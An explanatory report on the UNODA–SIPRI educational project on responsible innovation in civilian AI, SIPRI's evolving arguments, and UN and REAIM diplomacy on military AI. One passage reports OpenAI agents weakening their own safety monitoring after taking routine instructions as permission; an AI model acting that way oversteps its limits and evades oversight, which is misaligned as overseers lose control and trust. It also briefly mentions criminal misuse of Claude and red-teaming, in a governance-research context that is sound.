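# The UNODA–SIPRI project on responsible innovation in AI and its place in SIPRI and UN work on AI governance

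## What did UNODA and SIPRI set up, and what did the project do?

Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security was a three-year educational project that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2023 to 2025, with European Union funding. It dealt with civilian AI, meaning AI researched, developed or deployed for non-military purposes, however others later use it. UNODA and SIPRI wanted the students, researchers and companies behind such systems to understand how their work could endanger international peace and what they could do about it. Diplomats at the UN mostly discuss civilian AI separately from military AI, meaning AI used by armed forces or developed for them, in weapons or elsewhere, and the project fell between the two discussions.

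### The two organisations and the EU's decision

UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks among states. The opening pages of the project's closing report, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink's *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025), describe SIPRI as an independent institute, founded in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament from open sources. Vincent Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's programme on AI governance, and Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at UNODA, ran the project.

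The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, made the case for pairing UNODA and SIPRI in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), the project document it sent to the member states. It argued that both bodies could bring together AI specialists from Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Americas, and that both had worked on other sciences with similar problems, including biotechnology. These claims come from a funding proposal, but the partners did have some experience. UNODA's *It's a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022) records that they ran a smaller pilot in 2022 with money from the Republic of Korea.

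The project's legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* of 18 November 2022. CFSP stands for Common Foreign and Security Policy, so the EU supported the project as part of its foreign policy. As reasons, the Council cited the EU's 2016 promise to contribute more to collective security, a 2018 European Commission statement that only global solutions will last because AI crosses borders so easily, and the EU's strategy against illicit firearms. The Council set aside EUR 1,782,285.71 and gave the partners 36 months from the signing of a funding agreement with UNODA.

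The project's stated objective was to get the civilian AI community more involved in reducing the risks that arise when "irresponsible actors" divert or misuse its work. UNODA and SIPRI were to explain how decisions about developing and releasing AI affect those risks, and to promote methods for handling them. They could teach, convene and publish, but the Council ruled out establishing new standards, principles or regulation, or entering areas that belong to the member states.

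### Dual-use technology and responsible innovation

The project was a response to the problem known as "dual-use", a term with two meanings. Arms control and export control specialists use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates about technology and society, it means anything with a benign intended use and a possible harmful one, where the harm can include political disinformation and cybercrime as well as war. SIPRI gives both definitions in the closing report, and the project used the broader one.

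Commercial drones illustrate the term. Companies sell them for farming and photography, and many now have AI features that let them navigate on their own or identify and track people and objects. Armed forces and armed groups have quickly adopted these features. SIPRI notes that DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any weaponisation of its products, yet combatants have used them on a massive scale, above all in the war in Ukraine.

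The European External Action Service argued that AI is harder to control than drones, which are physical objects that customs officers can stop. It reasoned that algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, private companies lead the research and guard their methods, and people with the skill to repurpose the technology live all over the world. Export controls and treaties may therefore come too late or miss their target, which was the argument for starting earlier, with the developers.

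That earlier step, called responsible innovation, means identifying, evaluating and reducing the possible harms of research or a product before its release. The UN Secretary-General had endorsed the approach for science and technology in general in 2018, according to SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*. Responsible innovation is a form of self-governance, and it depends on developers knowing that their work could cause harm.

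UNODA and SIPRI started from the premise that people working on civilian AI are too often unaware of what the misuse of their work could do to international peace, and unsure how they could help prevent it. On its project page, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, UNODA attributes this finding to earlier work by the two organisations. The European External Action Service added that some developers are hesitant to join the discussions that arms control specialists already hold. The project's plan made room for teaching, which might address the lack of awareness, and for introductions to address the hesitancy.

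At the launch, Boulanin said in a statement published by SIPRI that states could not deal with misuse on their own and that AI developers, who understand the technology best, "can serve as a first line of defence". The DJI case suggests a limit to this. The company knew about the danger and publicly objected to it, but its drones were still used in war. Developers have most influence over what they build and how they release it, and much less over what buyers do afterwards.

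### What the partners organised

SIPRI counts seven expert dialogues, two public panels, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with university faculty. The partners delivered close to what they had offered in the October 2022 proposal.

| Activity | Proposed (European External Action Service) | Held (SIPRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert dialogues | Up to 9, including 2 open to the public | 7, plus 2 public panels |
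| Industry roundtables | Up to 6 | 6 |
| Workshops | 4 regional, 1 international | 5 |
| Faculty roundtables | No separate number | 4 |

The dialogues were small. The first brought together 15 experts from industry, academia, civil society and government for two days in September 2023, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a running record of project news. They discussed which trends in AI research might create risks. A public event in May 2024 covered what AI researchers could learn from the biotechnology industry, which has dealt with misuse for longer. For the industry roundtables, the European External Action Service had proposed topics such as the law that applies to AI companies and the incentives a company might have to look for misuse.

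The faculty roundtables took up a practical question, namely where in a technical degree this subject could go. One took place at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon in June 2024. Another, a two-hour session in Brussels that November, gave professors and curriculum developers a chance to compare existing practice and look for gaps, as FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024) describes. (FARI is a Brussels AI institute.)

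Students were the priority, and UNODA reports who attended three of the workshops. There were 24 participants from 17 countries in Malmö in November 2023, 18 from 13 countries in Tallinn in February 2024, and 18 from 11 countries in Lisbon in June 2024, for a total of 60. UNODA names 29 countries, including the United States, Iran, Syria, Bangladesh and Ecuador. China and India were represented at all three workshops. Africa was poorly represented, with Egypt the only African country listed.

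The original plan was to pair an EU university with one from another region for each regional workshop, covering Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific in turn. But the partners UNODA names for the first three workshops are all universities in the host countries. The organizers scheduled the fourth for Brussels in November 2024 and offered to pay travel and accommodation for students from elsewhere. The series first left Europe in May 2025, for a two-day workshop at New York University and UN headquarters that mixed students with researchers and teachers. The project therefore reached other regions mostly by bringing individual students to Europe, which makes for a varied group but has less lasting effect on universities in the students' home regions.

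### What a student did in a workshop

The partners later released teaching slides, UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), as a model for other teachers. The slides lay out three sessions, which fit the topics listed in a Malmö participant's online post, Negishi's *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*: how AI development and diffusion create risks, how to mitigate them, what responsible innovation is, and possible risk scenarios.

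The first session opens with the effects of technology on society and why they are worth studying, and draws distinctions such as that between intended use and misuse. It then turns to the meaning of "peace and security", which UNODA extends beyond states and armies to people's needs and rights. Students then split into groups of four or five and spend 15 minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace in that wide sense, before presenting them to the class. The teacher sorts the answers into two pathways, military adoption and civilian adoption, and introduces a working definition of risk:

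*risk = likelihood × impact*

An unlikely event can therefore matter a lot if its consequences are severe enough. The slides also give a second version, hazard × exposure × vulnerability, which treats the source of danger, the people exposed to it and their ability to withstand it as separate factors.

Risks are then divided by cause. Misuse risk comes from deliberate abuse, accidental risk from unintended effects of the intended use, and structural risk from AI's broader effects on economies, politics and power. This division is broader than the Council's decision, which covers only diversion and misuse. Finally, students look for misuse potential in their own research and ask whether it comes from how they develop the work or how they spread it.

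In the second session, students map who governs AI and how, from binding law to voluntary standards and company self-regulation. They also learn that governance is difficult because definitions are contested, institutions move slowly and the great powers compete. UNODA presents responsible innovation as something developers can do in the meantime, and even as a way around geopolitical deadlock. The claim about deadlock seems optimistic, because a laboratory that takes care does little to restrain careless ones in other countries, although it can act without waiting for a treaty.

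The third session is practical and covers a three-step risk assessment. The slides leave the lists of possible fixes blank, presumably for the class to fill in. As an invented example, suppose a student writes software that lets a crop-survey drone follow a moving object.

1. **Map the risk.** What could go wrong? An armed group might use the software to follow a vehicle. UNODA suggests several methods for this step, including fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and the Delphi technique, which collects expert judgements over repeated rounds.
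2. **Decide whether the risk is tolerable.** The student can accept it, mitigate it, avoid it by stopping development, or transfer it to someone better placed to act. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely where peace and security are at stake.
3. **Choose an intervention.** A technical fix might limit what the software can track. A "diffusion fix" changes how the work spreads, for example by giving the code only to users whose identity the student has checked. If neither is enough, the student passes the matter sideways to peers or upwards to the university, the government or lawmakers.

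The third step is perhaps the most useful for a beginner, because some problems are too big for an engineer to solve alone. But it depends on having someone to take the problem to, and a master's student may have no obvious person to call.

Participants in Tallinn and Lisbon tried out these ideas in a scenario exercise with a format borrowed from computer security, in which a red team looks for ways to misuse a technology and a blue team looks for safeguards. UNODA does not describe the scenarios in its accounts of the two events. The format is useful because it gives developers, who usually focus on making a system work, a reason to think about how someone might abuse it.

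### The handbook, and what the numbers measure

The partners also wrote material for teachers who would never attend a workshop, since a workshop for 18 people cannot reach a whole profession. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, by Ovink, Boulanin and Palayer, came out in July 2025. It collects the basic knowledge a practitioner needs to understand, evaluate and mitigate the risks of misuse during research. UNODA intends it for educators who want to add the material to an existing course and for people reading on their own. The most practical part for a teacher is probably the 21-page chapter *Responsible innovation for peace and security – a how-to guide*. Together with the model slides, which come with learning goals and discussion questions, it gives a computer science lecturer with no background in disarmament enough material to run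 a few classes.

The project's published figures do not show how many lecturers have done so. They cover how many events took place, who came to some of them and what the partners produced, but not whether participants knew more afterwards or worked differently. The European External Action Service had promised surveys before and after the activities to demonstrate their short- and long-term value, and the Council planned to base its own evaluation on quarterly reports by UNODA and SIPRI. The list of project materials in UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* includes the handbook and the closing report, but no survey results or evaluation. The partners may have reported such results to the Council privately.

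Good survey scores would need careful interpretation, because UNODA and SIPRI selected students for the Brussels workshop partly for their motivation, and participants probably cared about the subject before they arrived. The behaviour that matters, such as holding back a model or raising a concern with an employer, would come years later, so a questionnaire on the second afternoon could not detect it. A follow-up would need money and staff, and UNODA names no successor on its project page.

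## How did SIPRI's case for responsible innovation change between 2020 and 2025?

SIPRI came to responsible innovation through its research on weapons. In 2020 its researchers recommended the approach to help arms control deal with military AI. By 2025 they were recommending it for civilian AI and to address a much wider set of dangers, from election interference to mass unemployment. They had also concluded that developers could not manage these dangers without governments.

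### Weapons first, then the people who build AI

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) presents a year-long study of how far weapons could already operate without human intervention. According to SIPRI, they wrote it for diplomats and civil society groups who needed to understand the technology. In a SIPRI press release, Boulanin said that engineers, "including civilian roboticists", should take more part in the talks on autonomous weapons. He wanted engineers to inform policymakers, but was not yet asking them to change their own work.

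In *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2018), UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised to work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation, peaceful applications and the "responsible dissemination of knowledge". He cited as a precedent the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Responsible innovation was one of many measures in the agenda, which also asked states to review the legality of new weapons and supported new measures, including binding ones, to keep humans in control of force. That December, the magazine UN Chronicle carried an appeal to innovators to "think before they code".

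SIPRI's next major study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), examined how AI might affect relations between nuclear-armed states. Its recommendations were for governments to carry out. As SIPRI summarised them in June 2020, they included transparency about national AI developments and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce suspicion. SIPRI turned to the role of laboratories and companies five months later.

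### The 2020 argument

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) started from the humanitarian risks of military AI, such as a biased system picking out the wrong person as a target, and its strategic risks, such as one state misreading another's AI programme and escalating a crisis.

They then traced these risks to the development, diffusion and use of the technology. Zoe Stanley-Lockman, a researcher on military innovation, argued in *Emerging AI governance for international security* (2021) that the risk of misuse begins even before anyone decides to develop a system. She connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's harm while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they can see the harm, change has become slow and expensive.

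In 2020, SIPRI argued that responsible innovation could serve arms control aims during development, diffusion and use. In a hypothetical case, a university group writes image-recognition software. During development, the group can test which people or objects the software confuses. Before diffusion, it can check who wants the code and why. To guide use, it can document the conditions in which the software fails. These steps could reduce wrongful attacks and the spread of military capability, although they are not arms control in the usual sense.

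The three researchers wanted to build on the growing number of responsible-AI initiatives and on export-control compliance, the internal procedures that companies and universities use to check whether they need a licence before sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad. Staff who run these checks already ask who will receive an item and for what purpose. But SIPRI noted in 2026 that it was still open to interpretation how multilateral export-control standards apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

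In December 2020 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out limits to this argument. Its *Envisioning Sustainable Security* called on people working in weapons control to recognise that promoting responsible innovation "is no substitute for political action, laws and policies". Article 36 also wanted them to debate whether to introduce some weapons technologies at all, which no developer's risk assessment can settle. SIPRI's researchers had presented responsible innovation as a support for arms control, so the disagreement was partly one of emphasis, and by 2025 they had moved closer to the critics' position.

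### The turn to civilian AI

SIPRI's case had partly changed by December 2022, when it and UNODA completed a pilot project. UNODA still described the pilot's subject as disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation, with responsible innovation as an "upstream" contribution, but the pilot's concerns now included the misuse or diversion of civilian technology. Postgraduates joined a week of online workshops, and the partners tested teaching materials with young practitioners before releasing them as factsheets, slides and animations.

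The partners also wrote an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine, about how work on responsible AI overlooks peace and security. According to a summary on downes.ca, it began with a drug-discovery case. Researchers had adapted a model that normally checks new medicines for toxicity, and found that it could invent potential chemical weapons. The case illustrated the new concern well because the research was civilian.

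In the project's closing report of November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues credit the breakthrough in generative AI with drawing wider attention to such dangers. The breakthrough does not explain why SIPRI turned to them, because the pilot was almost over when the Council approved the larger project, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It probably did more to attract an audience for the project. Meanwhile, SIPRI continued its research on military AI and published a study of its procurement in February 2026.

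### Three ways civilian AI can endanger peace

The 2025 report starts from civilian AI and sorts the dangers into misuse, accidental and structural risks, the same categories students learned about in the workshops.

Its example of political misuse is an AI-generated audio clip that appeared in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were supposed to stay silent about the vote. In the clip, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He denied that it was real, but it spread and he lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Boulanin and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the clip decided the election, and that nobody has firmly established that Russia helped to make it.

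AI can create risks by accident, as when chatbot errors accumulate online and people gradually stop trusting what they read, including what governments tell them. If a cyberattack then paralysed part of the economy, a government could find it harder to calm calls for action against whichever state the public blamed. This chain of events is plausible but long, and the paper gives no example in which all of it has happened.

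One of the SIPRI researchers' examples of structural risk is the dispute over whether companies should make the most advanced AI openly available. Open release could help armed groups and rival militaries, while restriction could push states that feel left behind towards other disruptive measures. The United States limited China's access to certain AI chips, and China responded with, among other things, a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls. In 2020 the researchers had seen export-control compliance as part of the solution, but in 2025 they also described export controls as a source of tension.

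Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, lets attackers operate on a much larger scale and may create new kinds of harm. In their view, this sets it apart from the ordinary goods that people have always turned to violent ends, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks that ISIS favoured. They have good evidence for the point about skill. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threats.

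### What the experts feared most

During the project's dialogues, Boulanin and colleagues surveyed experts from government, academia, civil society and industry on which kinds of AI misuse worried them. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 5 about the use of AI in political efforts (such as surveillance, deception and persuasion), cyberattacks and physical attacks. They also judged whether generative AI was "game-changing", meaning that it introduced new threats, or mainly expanded or altered existing ones. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

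| Domain | Rated concern at 5 | Average concern | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyber | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

These are the views of about 15 people the project invited, not of experts in general. The political question was also very broad, which may have raised its score. The many elections of 2024 went less badly than analysts had feared. Boulanin and colleagues say that AI had no dramatic effect on the results, partly because companies and policymakers had taken precautions.

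The discussion after the survey may be more informative than the scores. The paper describes a familiarity bias, in which AI specialists stressed the new abilities AI gives an attacker, while specialists in a particular threat compared AI with earlier technologies and were less impressed. It describes the same split in writing on biological weapons, where AI researchers worry that models make dangerous knowledge easier to get, and biosecurity experts answer that an attacker still needs intent, skill and money.

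The survey covered only misuse. In discussion, experts disagreed much more about accidental and structural risks, because many of these depend on how far AI will advance. The 2025 report presents the views of people who expected progress to slow for lack of training data, computing power or better algorithms, citing a June 2024 post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and a September 2025 essay by the researcher Gary Marcus.

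AI progress has since sped up. The evaluator METR (November 2026), in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Computing power was also less of a barrier than some expected. Anthropic (December 2026), in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

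Milder forms of some risks that the 2025 report treated as speculative have also begun to appear. ABC News (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. These cases are much less serious than AI seizing critical infrastructure, the scenario that worried safety experts describe, but they are no longer hypothetical. Another doubt in the report, that society will take decades to absorb even very capable AI, cannot be tested in one year.

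### Large companies, small firms and universities

Boulanin and colleagues found most activity at the largest companies. These companies test their models with benchmarks (sets of questions written by specialists) and red teams (which try to make a model behave harmfully). They then filter training data and outputs, check users' identities or watch for suspicious use. Boston Dynamics developed a way to detect weapons mounted on its robot dogs.

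Such tests miss some kinds of misuse. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI looked for malware and misleading political content, but the misuse it then encountered included spam for a dubious medical product and racist role-play. Outsiders also have trouble judging the tests because companies publish little technical detail. In a closed dialogue, company representatives defended this by saying that details could help attackers get around the safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some information from the public, but a weaker one for excluding vetted independent evaluators. The paper recommends that companies give such evaluators access.

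Small firms told the project that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They had no staff for elaborate risk assessments and asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

Academics had a different problem in that much of their work is theoretical, and doctoral students said it took some imagination to see how anyone could misuse it. When the danger is more obvious, as with an algorithm that controls a swarm of drones, a university review board can often advise. But researchers usually have to approach the board themselves, and junior researchers often do not. Academic careers depend on publishing, and universities do not reward caution. The paper lists four universities as exceptions because they have tried to bring ethics and responsible innovation into technical teaching. One is New York University, which hosted the project's 2025 workshop.

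### Why self-governance falls short

Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. All companies would benefit in the long run if all developed AI carefully, but careful testing takes time, and a company that waits may lose the market to one that does not. Researchers face a similar choice when they race to publish. Awareness alone does not remove this pressure, because a developer who understands the danger can still fear that a competitor will get there first.

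SIPRI notes that after ChatGPT appeared, competitors including Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed out their own products. In 2025, as the new US administration attacked some safeguards as partisan, Meta and YouTube announced that they would loosen restrictions. SIPRI concludes that governments must set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally, since rules in one country leave companies elsewhere free to cut corners.

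Large companies counter that they understand the technology best, and that heavy regulation would slow innovation and help competitors in laxer countries. The concern about competitors is itself an argument for international rules, but the companies prefer light national regulation and doubt that a UN body could keep up. They have had some success. During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, companies lobbied against a legal duty to evaluate whether their models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and the member states settled on a voluntary code of practice.

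Some US states have since made parts of the 2025 report's recommendations compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The New York act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). These laws address disclosure and outside scrutiny at the richest companies. They do little for the small firms and universities where the project found the least capacity, and an audit does not necessarily give outsiders access to models without their safety restrictions, as the 2025 report recommended.

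### One method for every risk?

Boulanin and colleagues sum up their first finding as "different diagnostics, same cure". Experts may disagree about which risks matter most, but responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of them. This is attractive to policymakers because they would not have to settle that disagreement before acting.

The authors qualify the claim considerably. They say that people who look for only one set of risks will not automatically deal with the others, that the process needs suitable tools and outside input, and that the methods are still at an early stage. The claim is weakest for structural risks. The authors write that the spread of AI will have geopolitical consequences "regardless of how it is done", and if so, no developer's precautions can prevent them. Responsible innovation is then a general way of asking questions that can reveal many kinds of risk,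 but it gives developers real control mainly over misuse and technical failure.

The evidence for the claim comes largely from participants. More than 200 experts contributed to the project, and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon reported that their safeguards had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse. The paper contains no figures for how much misuse got through, and no comparison between developers who used the methods and those who did not. The companies also had an interest in describing their safeguards as effective.

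A worked case shows more clearly what the method can do. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, apply it to robotics software and designs that anyone can download. The paper is not an independent test, since Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, sat on the project's advisory board and the EU grant supported the work. It includes an example of a risk matrix, which puts numbers on the workshops' formula of likelihood times impact:

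| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1 (low risk) | 2 (low risk) | 3 (medium risk) |
| Medium (2) | 2 (low risk) | 4 (medium risk) | 6 (high risk) |
| High (3) | 3 (medium risk) | 6 (high risk) | 9 (high risk) |

Righetti and Boulanin compare flight-control software for drones with an open-source surgical robot. Someone could misuse either, but they consider the drone software riskier because people can misuse it more directly and, since drones move, on a larger scale. They assign no numbers, so these scores are only illustrative. Drone software with high likelihood (3) and high severity (3) scores 9, which calls for drastic measures or for not releasing it. A surgical robot with low likelihood (1) and medium severity (2) scores 2, and its makers might simply publish it.

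Small changes in judgement can alter the outcome. If another assessor thinks a misused surgical robot could do severe harm, its score rises to 3. A score of 3 is "medium" on the grid but low risk in the key printed with it, and a score of 6 falls into both the medium and high bands of the key. Righetti and Boulanin recommend involving people with different views, partly because such assessments are subjective.

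The drone case also shows that the matrix provides no way to decide what counts as misuse. Many Ukrainian manufacturers of attack drones now use Betaflight, a free flight-control program. Righetti and Boulanin note that military use is not necessarily harmful, and in the 2025 report Boulanin and colleagues observe that several European countries became less worried about the weaponisation of civilian technology after seeing it help Ukraine defend itself. Two assessors could agree on exactly how a piece of software will be used and still disagree about whether that use is harmful.

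When work does look dangerous, developers can limit its release without withholding it entirely. They can check who gets access, as companies that synthesise genes already do, release software in stages, or remove some functions. Righetti and Boulanin want universities to teach these options, and funders and journals to reward risk assessment. They also suggest that roboticists screen high-risk material before publication and agree on red lines for its use. They expect agreement on red lines to be difficult, noting that states have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and are still divided over what should be off-limits.

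## How did military AI reach the REAIM summits and the UN General Assembly?

For about a decade, diplomats discussed military AI mainly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties. These talks cover only weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2023 the Netherlands opened a wider discussion outside the UN at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The following year, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly.

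### Autonomous weapons, and what the talks left out

A group of governmental experts has led the CCW talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, reports that by the end of 2025 states in the group agreed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for their use. Support had also grown for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest.

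States still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier and which count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that perform all three tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. New Zealand and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that listing identification separately could make the talks too narrow. Bruun and colleagues point out that states care about such wording because it affects which weapons a future agreement would not restrict.

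The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties reached consensus on a text that could lead to global rules. At the treaty's Review Conference that November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

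Even a strong agreement would have left out much of what armed forces do with AI. A system that recommends targets for a human to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran. If such a system suggests a hundred targets and an officer has one minute to check each, a human makes every decision but may not have enough time to notice an error. Armed forces also use AI for intelligence, logistics and cyber defence, which may involve no weapon.

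In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) call autonomous weapons a narrow subset of military AI. The three, who work for the human rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, welcomed the General Assembly's attempt to broaden the discussion, especially to the "decision support systems" that help commanders choose what to do.

### The REAIM summits

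The Dutch government wanted the REAIM summits to cover more than autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers as well as diplomats. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, five months later than planned.

Each summit produced a voluntary document, and support fell over time. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul, but China did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China declined.

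Despite the decline, states may still be interested in the meetings. Kenya has announced a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States has become less supportive of REAIM but has not rejected it the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. It has, however, suspended work on its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it had promoted among like-minded states.

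The Hague summit also led to an independent Global Commission, which was to draw up short- and long-term recommendations for governments and others. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. As its title suggests, the commission wanted people to build responsibility into military AI from the design stage. This idea is close to the responsible innovation that UNODA and SIPRI were teaching to civilian developers. Bruun and colleagues note that the launch kept the REAIM process active while the third summit was on hold.

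REAIM has one obvious gap in its membership, because the organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The three forums that now discuss military AI differ in who can take part and how they reach decisions:

| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Autonomous weapons | 128 treaty parties; others may attend | Consensus |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | Invited states, companies, researchers, civil society | Each state chooses whether to endorse |
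| UN General Assembly | Both | All UN members | Majority vote |

### How the General Assembly took up the subject

The General Assembly's first step was resolution 79/239 of December 2024, in which it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The First Committee, where states draft and first vote on disarmament resolutions, had approved the text by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

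The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) applies to military AI at every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning, but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". This boundary is hard to apply to general-purpose technology. Suppose a company trains a language model for office work, and an army later buys it to summarise intelligence reports. The resolution clearly covers the army's purchase and use of the model. It is less clear whether it covers the original training, although choices made then will affect how well the model works for the army. The UNODA–SIPRI project dealt with this earlier stage, but as part of its work on civilian AI.

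António Guterres published the resulting report, A/80/78, in June 2025. It summarises 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A year earlier, 73 states had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states' positions on military AI as a whole were less developed. The governments that replied saw benefits in speed, precision and better protection of civilians. They also worried about having less time for targeting decisions, losing human control and escalating a conflict by mistake. Guterres recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

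The Netherlands and South Korea then proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva. Their delegates told the First Committee that the approach was gradual because some states were ready to move quickly and others were still working out a national policy. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the proposal as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against it.

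### The objections

The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A year later, under the Trump administration, its delegate told the First Committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with authority over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation. The United States remained willing to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

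The US was objecting to where the talks might lead, since resolution 80/58 only arranged a meeting and set no rules for armed forces. Its concern had some basis, because many states want binding rules on military AI, beginning with autonomous weapons, and the sponsors had deliberately left the final goal open.

Russia also objected to the content. Its delegate described "responsible use" as a Western concept with criteria that humanitarian law does not contain, and accused the sponsors of exaggerating the risks. Russia argued that AI in weapons can make errors less likely. It also doubted the value of a separate meeting, saying that similar consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 had merely repeated the known positions of a limited number of states. The claim that few states were involved seems weak, because Bruun and colleagues count 96 states at those consultations,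 about half the UN's membership.

Russia wanted to move the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members but decides by consensus, so Russia could block any result it disliked. The United States had already opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there in 2026, so the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Just Security suggests that Russia may have made the proposal mischievously, knowing that the United States would probably oppose it.

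Some states that voted in favour shared some of Russia's complaints. Mexico's delegate said that states had not yet agreed what "responsible" means and that the sponsors should not decide this in advance. Mexico also objected to language that treated talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive. India denied that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict, while Egypt wanted stronger language on human control and more attention to risks than to opportunities. The 167 states that voted in favour therefore agreed much more on the need to discuss military AI than on the substance.

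The worry about small groups also applied to REAIM. Guterres's report records the view that initiatives outside the UN are useful but could fragment the effort and undermine more inclusive talks. Largely the same states sponsor the UN resolutions and run the summits, so they have to defend both. Their 2024 resolution encourages exchanges in different, complementary forums. According to Just Security, they will probably argue that the summits bring in people from outside government, including from industry, who can add to a universal process. This is a fair defence of REAIM as a place to meet, but a weaker defence of it as a place to write principles, because Russia and others have no part in drafting them.

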